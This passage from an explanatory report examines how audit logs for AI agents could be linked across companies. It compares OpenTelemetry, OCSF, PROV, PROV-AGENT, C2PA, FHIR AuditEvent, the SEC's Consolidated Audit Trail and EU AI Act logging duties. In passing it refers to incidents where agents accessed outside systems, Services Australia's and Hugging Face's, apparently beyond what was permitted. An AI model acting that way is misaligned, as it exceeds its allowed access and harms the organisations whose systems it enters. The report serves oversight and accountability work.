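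A record in another domain may still not be enough, because it covers only what reached that domain. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which each computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. The system guarantees that a fault will eventually be detected and linked to a faulty computer, but only if a correctly working computer observes the fault's effects. If an employee at B typed 400 and B blamed its agent, the records at A and C could not show that B was lying, because A and C would have seen the same messages either way.

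### When no independent record exists

If B and C collude, they can both produce logs in which A asked for 400. A can disprove this if it has a signed acknowledgement from B for 40. Without one, A has only its own log against two that agree, and an investigator who counted logs would reach the wrong answer. If A joins the collusion, perhaps to deceive an insurer, the investigator would need evidence from somebody outside the group, such as the bank, the carrier or the model provider. If those outside parties are also involved, or have kept no records, the investigator cannot find out what happened by comparing records.

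A counterparty that keeps no records creates the same difficulty even if it is honest. In the Medicare case, anything Services Australia's logs don't show has to come from OpenAI's account. A counterparty that keeps logs may still have only part of the evidence. Kuan told Zorz in an interview that Hugging Face, in its report on the July intrusion, counted roughly 17,600 actions by the agent but found that only some of the agent's logs were retrievable.

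In such a case, Zhao would have an auditor report that the question can't be settled from the records and name the missing record that would have settled it. Somebody still has to pay for the extra 360 pumps, so it would help if A, B and C agreed in their contracts who bears the loss when a required record is missing. Otherwise, a company that made a mistake may be better off without a log that proves it.

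## Existing logging and provenance standards that could be adapted

A contract that makes B pay for a missing record must specify what the record should contain. A, B and C could adopt one of the formats written for agents in 2026, but those are still drafts with few known users. They might prefer a standard that already has working software and people who know how to use it. Candidates come from fields such as software monitoring, journalism, health care and share trading, but none covers everything an investigator would want to know about the pump order.

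### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

W3C's trace header connects entries but leaves their contents to each company. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions fill in some of the contents by giving common details standard names, so that one tool can read data from many programs. The names for generative AI start with `gen_ai`. Each call to a model gets a span, and so does each tool call. Both sit under a span for the agent's whole job. B's record of the pump order might look like this:

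```
invoke_agent sourcing-b
├── chat provider-m-large-2026-10
├── execute_tool get_catalogue
├── chat provider-m-large-2026-10
└── execute_tool place_order
```

These are the main attributes across the spans:

| Attribute | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of work | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | The agent | `sourcing-b` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The model provider | `provider-m` |
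| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model B asked for, and the one that replied | `provider-m-large-2026-10` |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | How much text the model read and wrote | 9,200 and 85 |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool | `place_order` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | What the agent passed to the tool | 400 pumps, if B has switched this on |

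If M had moved B to a newer model under the same name, a difference between the two model attributes could reveal the change.

Prompts, replies and tool arguments are optional and off by default because they often contain personal information, as the monitoring company OpenObserve explains. With the standard settings, B's log would show that the agent placed an order and how long the order took, but not that it was for 400 pumps. To record the quantity, B would have to turn on content recording before anything went wrong. The tree also doesn't show which model reply led to the order, because the two spans are side by side. An identifier for the tool call connects them, but the model's span records it only as part of the reply's text, which is also off by default.

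The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and in May the database company Greptime (2026) found no public date for a stable version. In June the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers ordinary chat, also has the status "Development", although OpenObserve describes those parts as mature.

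Renamed attributes are more awkward for an investigator searching last year's logs than for an engineer watching a dashboard. For example, in 2025 OpenTelemetry replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name would miss older entries. Each log should therefore identify the version of the conventions it follows, which OpenTelemetry's data format allows.

For an audit trail, the bigger gaps are authority and integrity. The conventions have no attribute for a delegation chain or an approval, and they provide no way to detect that B has edited a span. Their main advantage is that many companies already use OpenTelemetry, so B may only need to turn on features that its software already has. Monitoring firms such as Datadog accept OpenTelemetry's AI data, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists separate conventions for MCP and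 for providers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

Security teams collect logs from dozens of products and spend a lot of time translating between their field names. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, defines one vocabulary for events such as logins, file changes and calls to a service. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* describes vendors "lining up" behind it. Amazon's Security Lake converts logs to OCSF as it collects them, according to Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake*.

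Version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added an AI profile, a set of extra fields that software can attach to existing kinds of event. According to AWS, the profile covers details such as the model, token counts and the roles in a conversation. It can be applied to events for service calls, database access and program launches, according to lmodel, a machine-readable version of the schema.

C could record the order as an "API Activity" event. This version leaves out some mandatory fields:

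```
{
  "class_uid": 6003,                        // API Activity
  "activity_id": 1,                         // Create
  "time": 1796133802460,                    // 14:03:22.460
  "status_id": 1,                           // Success
  "actor": { "user": { "name": "company-b-sourcing" } },
  "api": { "operation": "create_order" },
  "metadata": { "correlation_uid": "7c1f...c583" },
  "unmapped": { "quantity": 400 }
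}
```

OCSF is a security schema and has no field for the number of pumps, so the quantity goes under `unmapped`, which holds data without a field of its own. C can write it there, but B might call the same thing `qty` or leave it out. The actor object can include the result of an access check and the policy behind it, but OCSF has no standard place for the chain from the buyer to A's agent to B's agent. It also doesn't link events with hashes.

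*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, shows how easily a mapping can go wrong. It sensibly puts agents' tool calls in the API Activity class, but its example labels activity number 1 "Agent Tool Use", whereas OCSF defines number 1 in that class as "Create". If B followed the example, a search for everything its agents had created would also return every web page they had read.

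OCSF would be most useful if a security incident had caused the order for 400 pumps. An investigator could see the order next to a login from an unfamiliar address or the theft of an API key. But OCSF isn't universal even among security products. Microsoft has a separate schema for agent events in Sentinel, its security monitoring service.

### W3C PROV

OpenTelemetry and OCSF both describe events. W3C's PROV describes how things came about, using the entities, activities and agents introduced earlier. In PROV, the pump order becomes a small graph:

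```
order for 400 pumps
   │ wasGeneratedBy
   ▼
sourcing job ── used ──▶ request for 40 pumps ── wasAttributedTo ──▶ A's purchasing agent
   │     └───── used ──▶ C's catalogue page ──── wasAttributedTo ──▶ supplier C
   │ wasAssociatedWith
   ▼
B's sourcing agent ── actedOnBehalfOf ──▶ company B
```

The order, request and catalogue page are entities, the sourcing job is an activity, and the rest are agents. Most arrows point from a result back to what it came from, so an investigator can start at the order for 400 and trace everything that went into it.

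PROV is well suited to combining accounts from several companies. It names everything with web-style identifiers, so if B and C use the same identifier for the order, their graphs join there. A company can also wrap its statements in a "bundle", which is itself an entity with an author. The combined graph could then contain B's claim that it ordered 40 pumps and C's claim that B ordered 400, each attributed to the company that made it.

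PROV is deliberately general, and leaves out much of what an audit needs. Times are optional. `actedOnBehalfOf` shows who bears responsibility for an agent, but not whether the agent was allowed to spend £500 or £50,000. PROV has no standard way to record that a policy blocked an attempted action, and no signatures or hashes of its own. Scientists use it widely to trace results back to data, and FHIR, a health care standard, draws on it for a resource that describes where a medical record came from.

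### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, tool calls and model calls as kinds of activity, and prompts and replies as entities. It links each model call to its prompt, its reply and a description of the model, including the temperature, and links each tool call to the model calls that informed it. For the pump order, these links would lead from the 400 to the tool call, then to the model's reply, and then to the prompt, a path that OpenTelemetry's default settings don't provide.

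Souza and colleagues implemented this in Flowcept, an open-source provenance system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A programmer adds one line above the code of an MCP tool, and Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and replies.

They tried it on a metal 3D printer. As the machine prints a part layer by layer, sensors measure the result, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts what different settings would do to the next layer. Another program scores the options, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one, based partly on its earlier choices. A bad choice at layer 2 can therefore affect the thousands of layers that may follow.

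The evaluation consists of five questions that the graph can answer:

1. What data led to this decision, back to the first sensor reading?
2. What did the agent decide at layer 2, what were its options and what reasoning did it give?
3. What were the prompt and reply behind a surprising decision?
4. Which later steps did the decision affect?
5. Where did an error start, and how far did it spread?

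These questions are close to what an investigator would ask about the pumps, and the working example is useful. But the evaluation is only a demonstration, and Souza and colleagues call it preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. They didn't measure how often the graph led to the true cause of an error, or how much the recording slowed the printer. The reasoning in the second question is also only the model's own account.

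The printer and the supercomputer also belong to the same laboratory. Flowcept gathers everything into one database, and nobody involved has a reason to hide an entry. Companies A, B and C would each have to run their own database and agree to let the others query it.

### C2PA's content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, created a standard for showing where a photo, video or document came from. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest to the file, with a hash of the file's contents, statements about how someone made or changed it, and a signature. When someone edits the file in software that supports the standard, the new manifest can include the old one, which preserves the file's history. Camera makers including Leica and Sony use these manifests, called "content credentials", and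 OpenAI adds them to images its models generate.

C2PA could help with the documents around the pump order. Suppose C publishes its catalogue as a signed PDF that mistakenly gives a minimum order of 400. If B's agent keeps the file, B can later prove that the figure came from C and that nobody at B added it. C could do the same with a signed purchase order from B. Neither company would need access to the other's logs.

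The standard can't replace the logs, though, because it describes files and not actions such as tool calls, approvals or refused payments. Much of what agents read is web text or raw data from a service, which usually arrives without credentials. Anyone can also remove a manifest, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing manifest proves nothing about a file's origin.

### Audit trails in health care

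Hospitals have exchanged patients' records across organisations for many years, and have had to show who looked at them. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a body that specifies how health software should use existing standards, covers this in a profile called Audit Trail and Node Authentication:

1. Before two machines exchange records, each proves its identity to the other with a certificate.
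2. When something relevant to security happens, such as a search for a patient's documents, the software writes an audit message in a standard format.
3. It sends the message to an audit repository, which keeps the messages apart from the software that produced them.

For many kinds of exchange, IHE specifies an audit message for each side. The hospital that asks for a scan records the request, and the hospital that supplies it records the disclosure, so an investigator can compare the two records. Without a similar specification, companies that use agents would have to negotiate this two-sided logging in their contracts.

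The newer format for these messages is AuditEvent, part of the FHIR standard from the health data organisation HL7. It would fit the pump order surprisingly well:

| Part of AuditEvent | In a hospital | In C's record of the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, with a role for each | A doctor, and the doctor's software | The buyer, A's agent and B's agent |
| Who started the event | The doctor | B's agent |
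| Policy that allowed it | The patient's consent | The access token |
| Purpose | Treatment, or an emergency | Restocking |
| Observer that wrote the entry | The records system | C's order service |
| Entities involved | The patient and the scan | The order |
| Action and outcome | Read, success | Create, success |

The observer has its own field, separate from the agents, so C can tell whether an account of the order came from B or from C's own system. Recording the purpose of an action is also useful. In an emergency, a doctor may be able to open a record that is normally closed to them, and the log shows that they gave the emergency as their reason. A log could similarly record a buyer's reason for overriding a spending limit.

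AuditEvent still needs some additions. It lists agents without ordering them in a chain, so it could show that the buyer and both agents were involved but not who delegated to whom. To avoid spreading private information, it normally refers to a medical record instead of copying it, so the number of pumps would stay in C's order system. It also has no field for the prompt or the model's version.

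The link between the two sides' messages is weak, because each organisation typically keeps its own repository and no central body matches the entries. *Basic Audit Log Patterns*, a newer IHE guide, gives both sides a place to log an identifier sent with the request. IHE protects the messages mainly by encrypting them in transit and restricting access to the repository, so a repository administrator might still be able to change an entry without leaving a trace.

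These standards have real users. Switzerland's electronic patient record, for example, is built on them and lets patients see who has opened their documents.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators require stock exchanges and brokers to report every order to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), where a central body links the reports into one history instead of leaving them in separate repositories. The CAT is the largest working example of an audit trail across organisations, and both its method and its difficulties are instructive.

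The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012 because investigators had been piecing together trades from sources in different formats. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recalls that translating the sources into one format introduced mistakes, and that investigators could not reliably match some sources because they had no fields in common. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

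#### How it links reports

The CAT doesn't need one identifier to travel with an order from beginning to end. Each firm uses its own order number, and each pair of neighbours shares a second number for the handover. If the CAT covered pumps, it would receive these reports:

| Reported by | Event | Firm's own number | Handover number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New order for 40 | A-17 | |
| A | Sent to B | A-17 | R-501 |
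| B | Received from A: 40 | B-88 | R-501 |
| B | Sent to C: 400 | B-88 | R-902 |
| C | Received from B: 400 | C-33 | R-902 |

The central body matches A-17 to R-501, R-501 to B-88, and so on, then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain".

In a daisy chain, A and C don't need to know about each other, so B could keep its customer's name from its supplier. But if B reported nothing, the connection between A's entries and C's would be lost. A trace identifier is better in this one respect, because it would still connect them.

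The order numbers must match exactly. CAT NMS Plan, the exchanges' website for the system, warns that if one firm sends an order as AB_0001 and the next reports it as AB001, "the audit trail will be broken". The quantity is not part of the match, so a handover sent as 40 and received as 400 could still link, which would let an investigator compare the two figures.

Orders are harder to trace when a broker merges several customers' orders into one, as A's agent might have merged requests for 40 and 360 pumps. CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (March 2026) includes plans for new codes that firms can use when their systems don't link the customers' orders to the combined one. So even under a legal duty to report, some firms could not report which customers' orders went into a trade in a form that software can follow.

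The process takes several days:

1. By 8 am on the day after a trade, firms report their data.
2. By noon, they receive a list of errors.
3. By 8 am on the second day, regulators can see the raw data.
4. By 8 am on the third day, firms must send corrections.
5. By 8 am on the sixth day, regulators get the corrected and linked version.

#### Error rates

Errors have become rare as a share of all records:

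| Trading in 2026 | Shares | Options |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
| June | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

The figures come from the March, June and July statistics in the CAT NMS Plan newsletters. Each is the number of errors divided by the number of records processed. Even a small percentage is a lot of errors at this volume. Firms' reports on shares averaged about 80 billion records a day in February and March, and at that volume July's rate would mean about 72 million errors a day.

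The links between firms are the most relevant part for agents. On 18 February, 1.53% of the share orders that firms reported receiving from each other initially had link errors, but only 0.03% did after corrections. Late reports probably explain much of the difference, since a recipient's entry can't be matched until the sender's arrives. Corrections don't always work, though, and two days later the equivalent rate for options only fell from 1.14% to 1.11%.

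These rates cover only the errors the system can detect. *Consolidated Audit Trail*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms for not correcting inaccurate data, including data the CAT had not flagged. If B reported 40 to the CAT for both the order it received and the order it sent, its reports could pass the automatic checks, and only C's report would contradict them.

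#### Cost

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Trading grew far more than the SEC had expected. In 2024 the system handled 154 trillion events and its cloud computing fees were $135 million, according to a notice on the US government's GovInfo site.

That is less than 90 cents per million events. Even if a system for agents cost 100 times as much per event, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would cost its operator about 32 dollars a year in cloud fees. The larger expense would probably be the work each company does to produce correct reports, which the CAT's own budget doesn't include.

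#### Privacy disputes

The CAT's original design required firms to report customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. Critics objected that the data could be stolen and that the system would monitor people who weren't suspected of anything. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defending a right "to participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". A class action also challenges the SEC's authority to require the system.

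The SEC has removed personal data in stages, dropping social security numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of US customers in 2025. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the old data. From 7 December the system is due to reject files that still contain the names, addresses or birth years.

Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. A broker converts the customer's social security number into a code, and a separate, isolated database converts that code into a second one, which is the same at every broker. A regulator who wants the customer's name has to ask a broker for it. The method works less well for foreign customers, who may have used different identity documents with different brokers and so have several codes.

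A, B and C could do something similar by recording A's buyer under the same code in all their logs, with only A able to match the code to a name. An investigator could then follow the buyer's orders without C learning who the buyer was. But a lasting code would let B and C build a profile of the buyer, so A might prefer to use a new code for each task.

There is also a good case for keeping detailed records. Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) cites a $47 million front-running scheme in which a trader's associate bought and sold shares just ahead of the trader's employer. SEC staff used CAT data to find the pattern, which might not have appeared in any single broker's log.

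#### Status in 2026

The CAT's future is uncertain. The exchanges and brokers that pay for it have fought over the costs, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out an order on how to divide them. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry trade body SIFMA, attributes large cost overruns to how the exchanges govern the system.

Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which created the CAT. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC would still collect much the same data, but it would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and retain the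 logs that prove it for three years. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, describes the plan as an end to decentralised governance.

An equivalent of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for AI agents would be harder to build. The SEC can compel every broker to report, and a share order has the same few terms everywhere. No authority has that power over A, B, C and M, and agents do many things besides placing orders. The CAT also doesn't record why anyone traded, so it would show an investigator that the quantity changed inside B, but not what B's agent had read.

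### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Actor | Authority | Linking across organisations | Integrity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Agent and model | No field | Trace identifier | None | Prompts and arguments, off by default |
| OCSF | User, account or program | Result of an access check | Correlation identifier | No links between entries | Type of action, with few business details |
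| W3C PROV | Any person, organisation or software | Who acted for whom, without limits | Shared web-style identifiers | None | Whatever the author describes |
| PROV-AGENT | Adds AI agents and models | As in PROV | As in PROV, but tested in one laboratory | None | Prompts, replies, inputs and outputs |
| C2PA | Signer of a file | None | Travels with the file | Hash and signature | The file and its history |
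| IHE and FHIR AuditEvent | Several, each with a role | Policy and purpose | Entries on both sides, sometimes with a shared identifier | Encrypted transfer and restricted storage | References to records |
| CAT | Firm and coded customer | Whose order it was, without limits | Central matching of neighbours' reports | Comparison of both sides' reports | Terms of the order |

Integrity is the easiest gap to fill from outside. A company can put a hash of any of these records, whatever the format, into a SCITT transparency log. Authority is harder, because B's software has to record it at the time.

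### Extending one format or mapping between several

Extending one format would be the simplest solution on paper, but it may not suit every organisation. OpenTelemetry is probably the best choice for the agent's side because it already has names for agents, models and tools, and someone could add attributes for delegation and approval. But C would have little reason to rebuild its order system around a format for monitoring software. If C also supplied hospitals, it might need AuditEvent, and its security team might depend on OCSF. The CAT suggests that even a legal mandate may not produce a single format. Firms send it data in a range of formats, and SEC staff have found that converting the data causes problems later.

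Mapping lets everyone keep their own format, but it takes continual work. The CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) lists for brokers which field at each exchange corresponds to which field in the CAT. It went through seven revisions between August 2024 and August 2026 because new exchanges opened, old ones changed their names and one moved to a new trading platform. The number of mappings also grows quickly as formats are added. Translating each of six formats into every other takes 30 one-way mappings, while translating each into one shared format takes only six.

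Mapping with a small common core therefore looks more workable than either a single format or free translation. Every company would keep its own format and add the same few fields:

- the trace identifier for the task
- an identifier for each message between two companies, which both of them log
- the agent that acted, and the delegation it acted under
- the time, with the largest likely clock error
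- a hash of the message exactly as it was sent or received.

OpenTelemetry, OCSF, PROV and FHIR all allow extra fields, so organisations could add one that links their records without first getting the maintainers' agreement. Most other details could differ between organisations, because an investigator can look up what another organisation means by `qty` but can't supply a missing link between two orders.

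The shared fields should come from the messages agents already exchange, not from each company's description of them. Two industry groups similarly told the SEC in 2023 that the CAT's two-sided reporting might have worked better if firms had derived their reports from FIX, the standard traders already use to send each other orders. For agents, this would mean taking the identifier and hash from the A2A or MCP message itself. If B and C both hashed the order as it crossed between them, the hashes would match even if B kept its log in OpenTelemetry and C used OCSF.

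Each company would also have to keep its original entries, because converting an entry to another format changes its bytes, so the original hash and signature no longer match. An investigator could search the converted copies, then check the important entries against the originals.

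## Legal duties to keep logs and the official standards

Whether B must keep its original entries, and for how long, depends partly on what its agent does. The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging duties for AI, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They wouldn't normally cover an agent that orders pumps.

### The duties in the AI Act

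The Act defines its own roles for companies. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. If B built its sourcing agent and also runs it, B is both. M supplies only a language model, which is covered by separate rules. C only receives the order, so it is neither a provider nor a deployer.

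Article 12 tells providers how to build a high-risk system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires that the system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
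- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The article sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance guide, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A company that followed it would build its logs around a reference database that most agents don't have.

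Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. In the Medicare case, six months would have been long enough, because OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the access. Six months could be too short for a commercial dispute, since a company can often sue over a contract several years later. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might be able to read how an agent worked long after the logs of its actions had been deleted.

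Both articles apply only to logs under the company's control. If B runs an agent for A and stores everything on its own servers, A may have no logs to keep.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

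| Serious incident | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete, so OpenAI would not have needed to wait until it had a detailed account. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare access, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Such a rule might have made OpenAI's staff more careful in July, when they rebuilt a system and cleared the agents' message board.

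But the report goes to a regulator, and nothing in Article 73 requires the provider to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered.

### Application dates after the 2026 amendments

The logging duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, match those that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives for logging:

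| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the postponement may not formally cover it. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

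Systems already on the market before the relevant date also generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this. For agents, it will be difficult to decide what counts as a significant change. B might replace the model behind its agent every few months without changing the harness, and the new model could behave quite differently.

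### Which agents are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift or many medical devices. Or its intended use may be on the list in Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Some examples:

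| Agent | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders pumps for a factory | Not high-risk | Purchasing is not on the list |
| Controls a safety function in a city's water supply | High-risk | Critical infrastructure |
| Shortlists job applicants | High-risk | Employment |
| Decides whether a person gets a loan | High-risk | Essential services |
| Converts job applications into one file format | Not high-risk | Exception for narrow procedural tasks |

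The exceptions don't apply to a system that profiles people.

This approach suits software with one job better than agents, which people can ask to do many kinds of work. If A's personnel department told the purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the agent would be doing high-risk work with a harness that wasn't built for it. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A could therefore become responsible for logging that the agent's maker never included. It is unclear whether one employee's request would change the "intended purpose".

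The logging duties would probably not have applied to the agent in the Medicare case, even if it had visited a European website. It was looking up statistics, which is not on the list. OpenAI was also still training the model, and the Act excludes research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty that doesn't depend on the high-risk list. Under the voluntary code of practice, these companies should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The duty has applied since August 2025, but it does not specify what an agent's log should contain, and it is less clear how it applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

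### How the duties divide the record

Suppose the companies in the pump order were recruiting instead. A uses B's agent to shortlist engineers. The agent runs on M's model and searches C's database of candidates. Each company's duties would be different:

| Company | Role under the Act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deployer | Keep any logs it controls |
| B | Provider | Build in logging, and keep any logs it controls |
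| C | Supplier of a service | Agree in writing to give B the information and help it needs to comply |
| M | Supplier of a model | The same as C, plus the rules for general-purpose models |

C's record of the searches is not a log generated by the high-risk system, so these articles would let C delete it the next day. The written agreement required by Article 25 comes closest to a duty that crosses organisations. B could use it to ask C for matching identifiers and a retention period. But the Act doesn't require either, and the agreement covers only what B needs for its own compliance, not what A or an investigator might need later.

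*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* identifies a related problem inside a single workflow. It argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. The paper is right that these often cause failures, but its legal conclusion seems less secure. Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a company could argue that ordinary system logs meet that test.

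A post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, raises a different objection. It suggests that an outsider's question about a log is "can I believe this one without believing you". Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, outside witnesses or any other protection against tampering by the operator, so B could comply with a log that it was able to rewrite.

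### ISO/IEC 24970

The Act leaves most technical detail to standards. A company doesn't have to follow them, but if it follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a published standard against the Act before the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only once the reference appears there.

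Two standards on logging are forthcoming, one international (ISO/IEC 24970) and one European. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. This division of work follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies to avoid duplicating effort.

ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by early June 2026, but ISO does not appear to have published it yet. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from Germany's standards institute DIN, lists the German edition as a project, although the page already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026.

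CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, shows what the standard covers. It sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three groups:

- **Operation**, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring**, such as signs of bias, inputs the system was not designed for, or a gradual change in the model's performance.
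- **Human oversight**, such as a person stepping in.

Companies choose which events to log according to risk. They must explain the choice in the technical documentation, along with the log's data structures, its interfaces with other systems and what happens when its memory fills up. That documentation would help an investigator in the same way as HANSARD's published list of what a system will record.

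Much of the rest is advice. In ISO's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the draft, entries "should be timestamped", and companies are to justify the accuracy of timestamps "where used". B could therefore follow the standard even if some of its entries had no timestamp. Any timestamp must be accurate enough for the type of event, but the draft sets no numerical limit like those for financial traders.

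The draft lists "decision handoffs" between AI systems as a possible source of log data, and has a clause on access for third parties. It also requires traceability between related events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. B could use that clause to link the request from A to the order to C in its own log. But the draft's general and traceability clauses don't require B to pass an identifier to C, or C to record one.

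The draft also doesn't require a particular exchange format. It mentions JSON, XML and protocol buffers as examples, and its information model is in an "informative" annex, which companies are free to ignore. A and B could both follow ISO/IEC 24970 and still be unable to load each other's logs. The final text may differ, but adding a mandatory format this late would be a surprisingly large change.

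Portail Qualité's sheet also lists ISO/IEC 25870, another ISO project, on data elements for reporting AI incidents. It may be more useful between organisations, because common elements would let two companies describe an incident in the same terms even if their logs remained incompatible.

### The European draft, prEN 18229-1

The second standard is the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies for this work. In May 2026 it went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. It applies to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

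The draft's structure follows Article 12 closely. Separate clauses cover events that could reveal a hazard or a substantial modification, events for monitoring after release, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. Another clause sets out the requirements for remote biometric identification. An annex shows how the standard relates to the Act's requirements. The draft also cites ISO/IEC 24970 as part of its own requirements, so a company would need both documents.

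VDE, a German electrical engineering association, explains that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. In the pump order, a new version of B's model would be an internal change, and a revised catalogue at C would be an external one. The draft also requires companies to keep reassessing which events to log. This is sensible because an operator may give an agent a new tool long after its release. If B let its agent pay suppliers as well as find them, B would have to consider whether to log payments.

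The draft has clauses on storage, retention and log protection, but none devoted to AI agents, counterparties or an exchange format. That is expected of a standard written to support Article 12, which focuses on one system and its provider.

The standards are also delayed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A draft that was still at enquiry in the summer would have to move unusually quickly to meet that target, and the Commission's review comes afterwards. The postponement to December 2027 leaves time to finish the standards and review them, but companies that are designing agents now have only drafts to work from.

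### The United States

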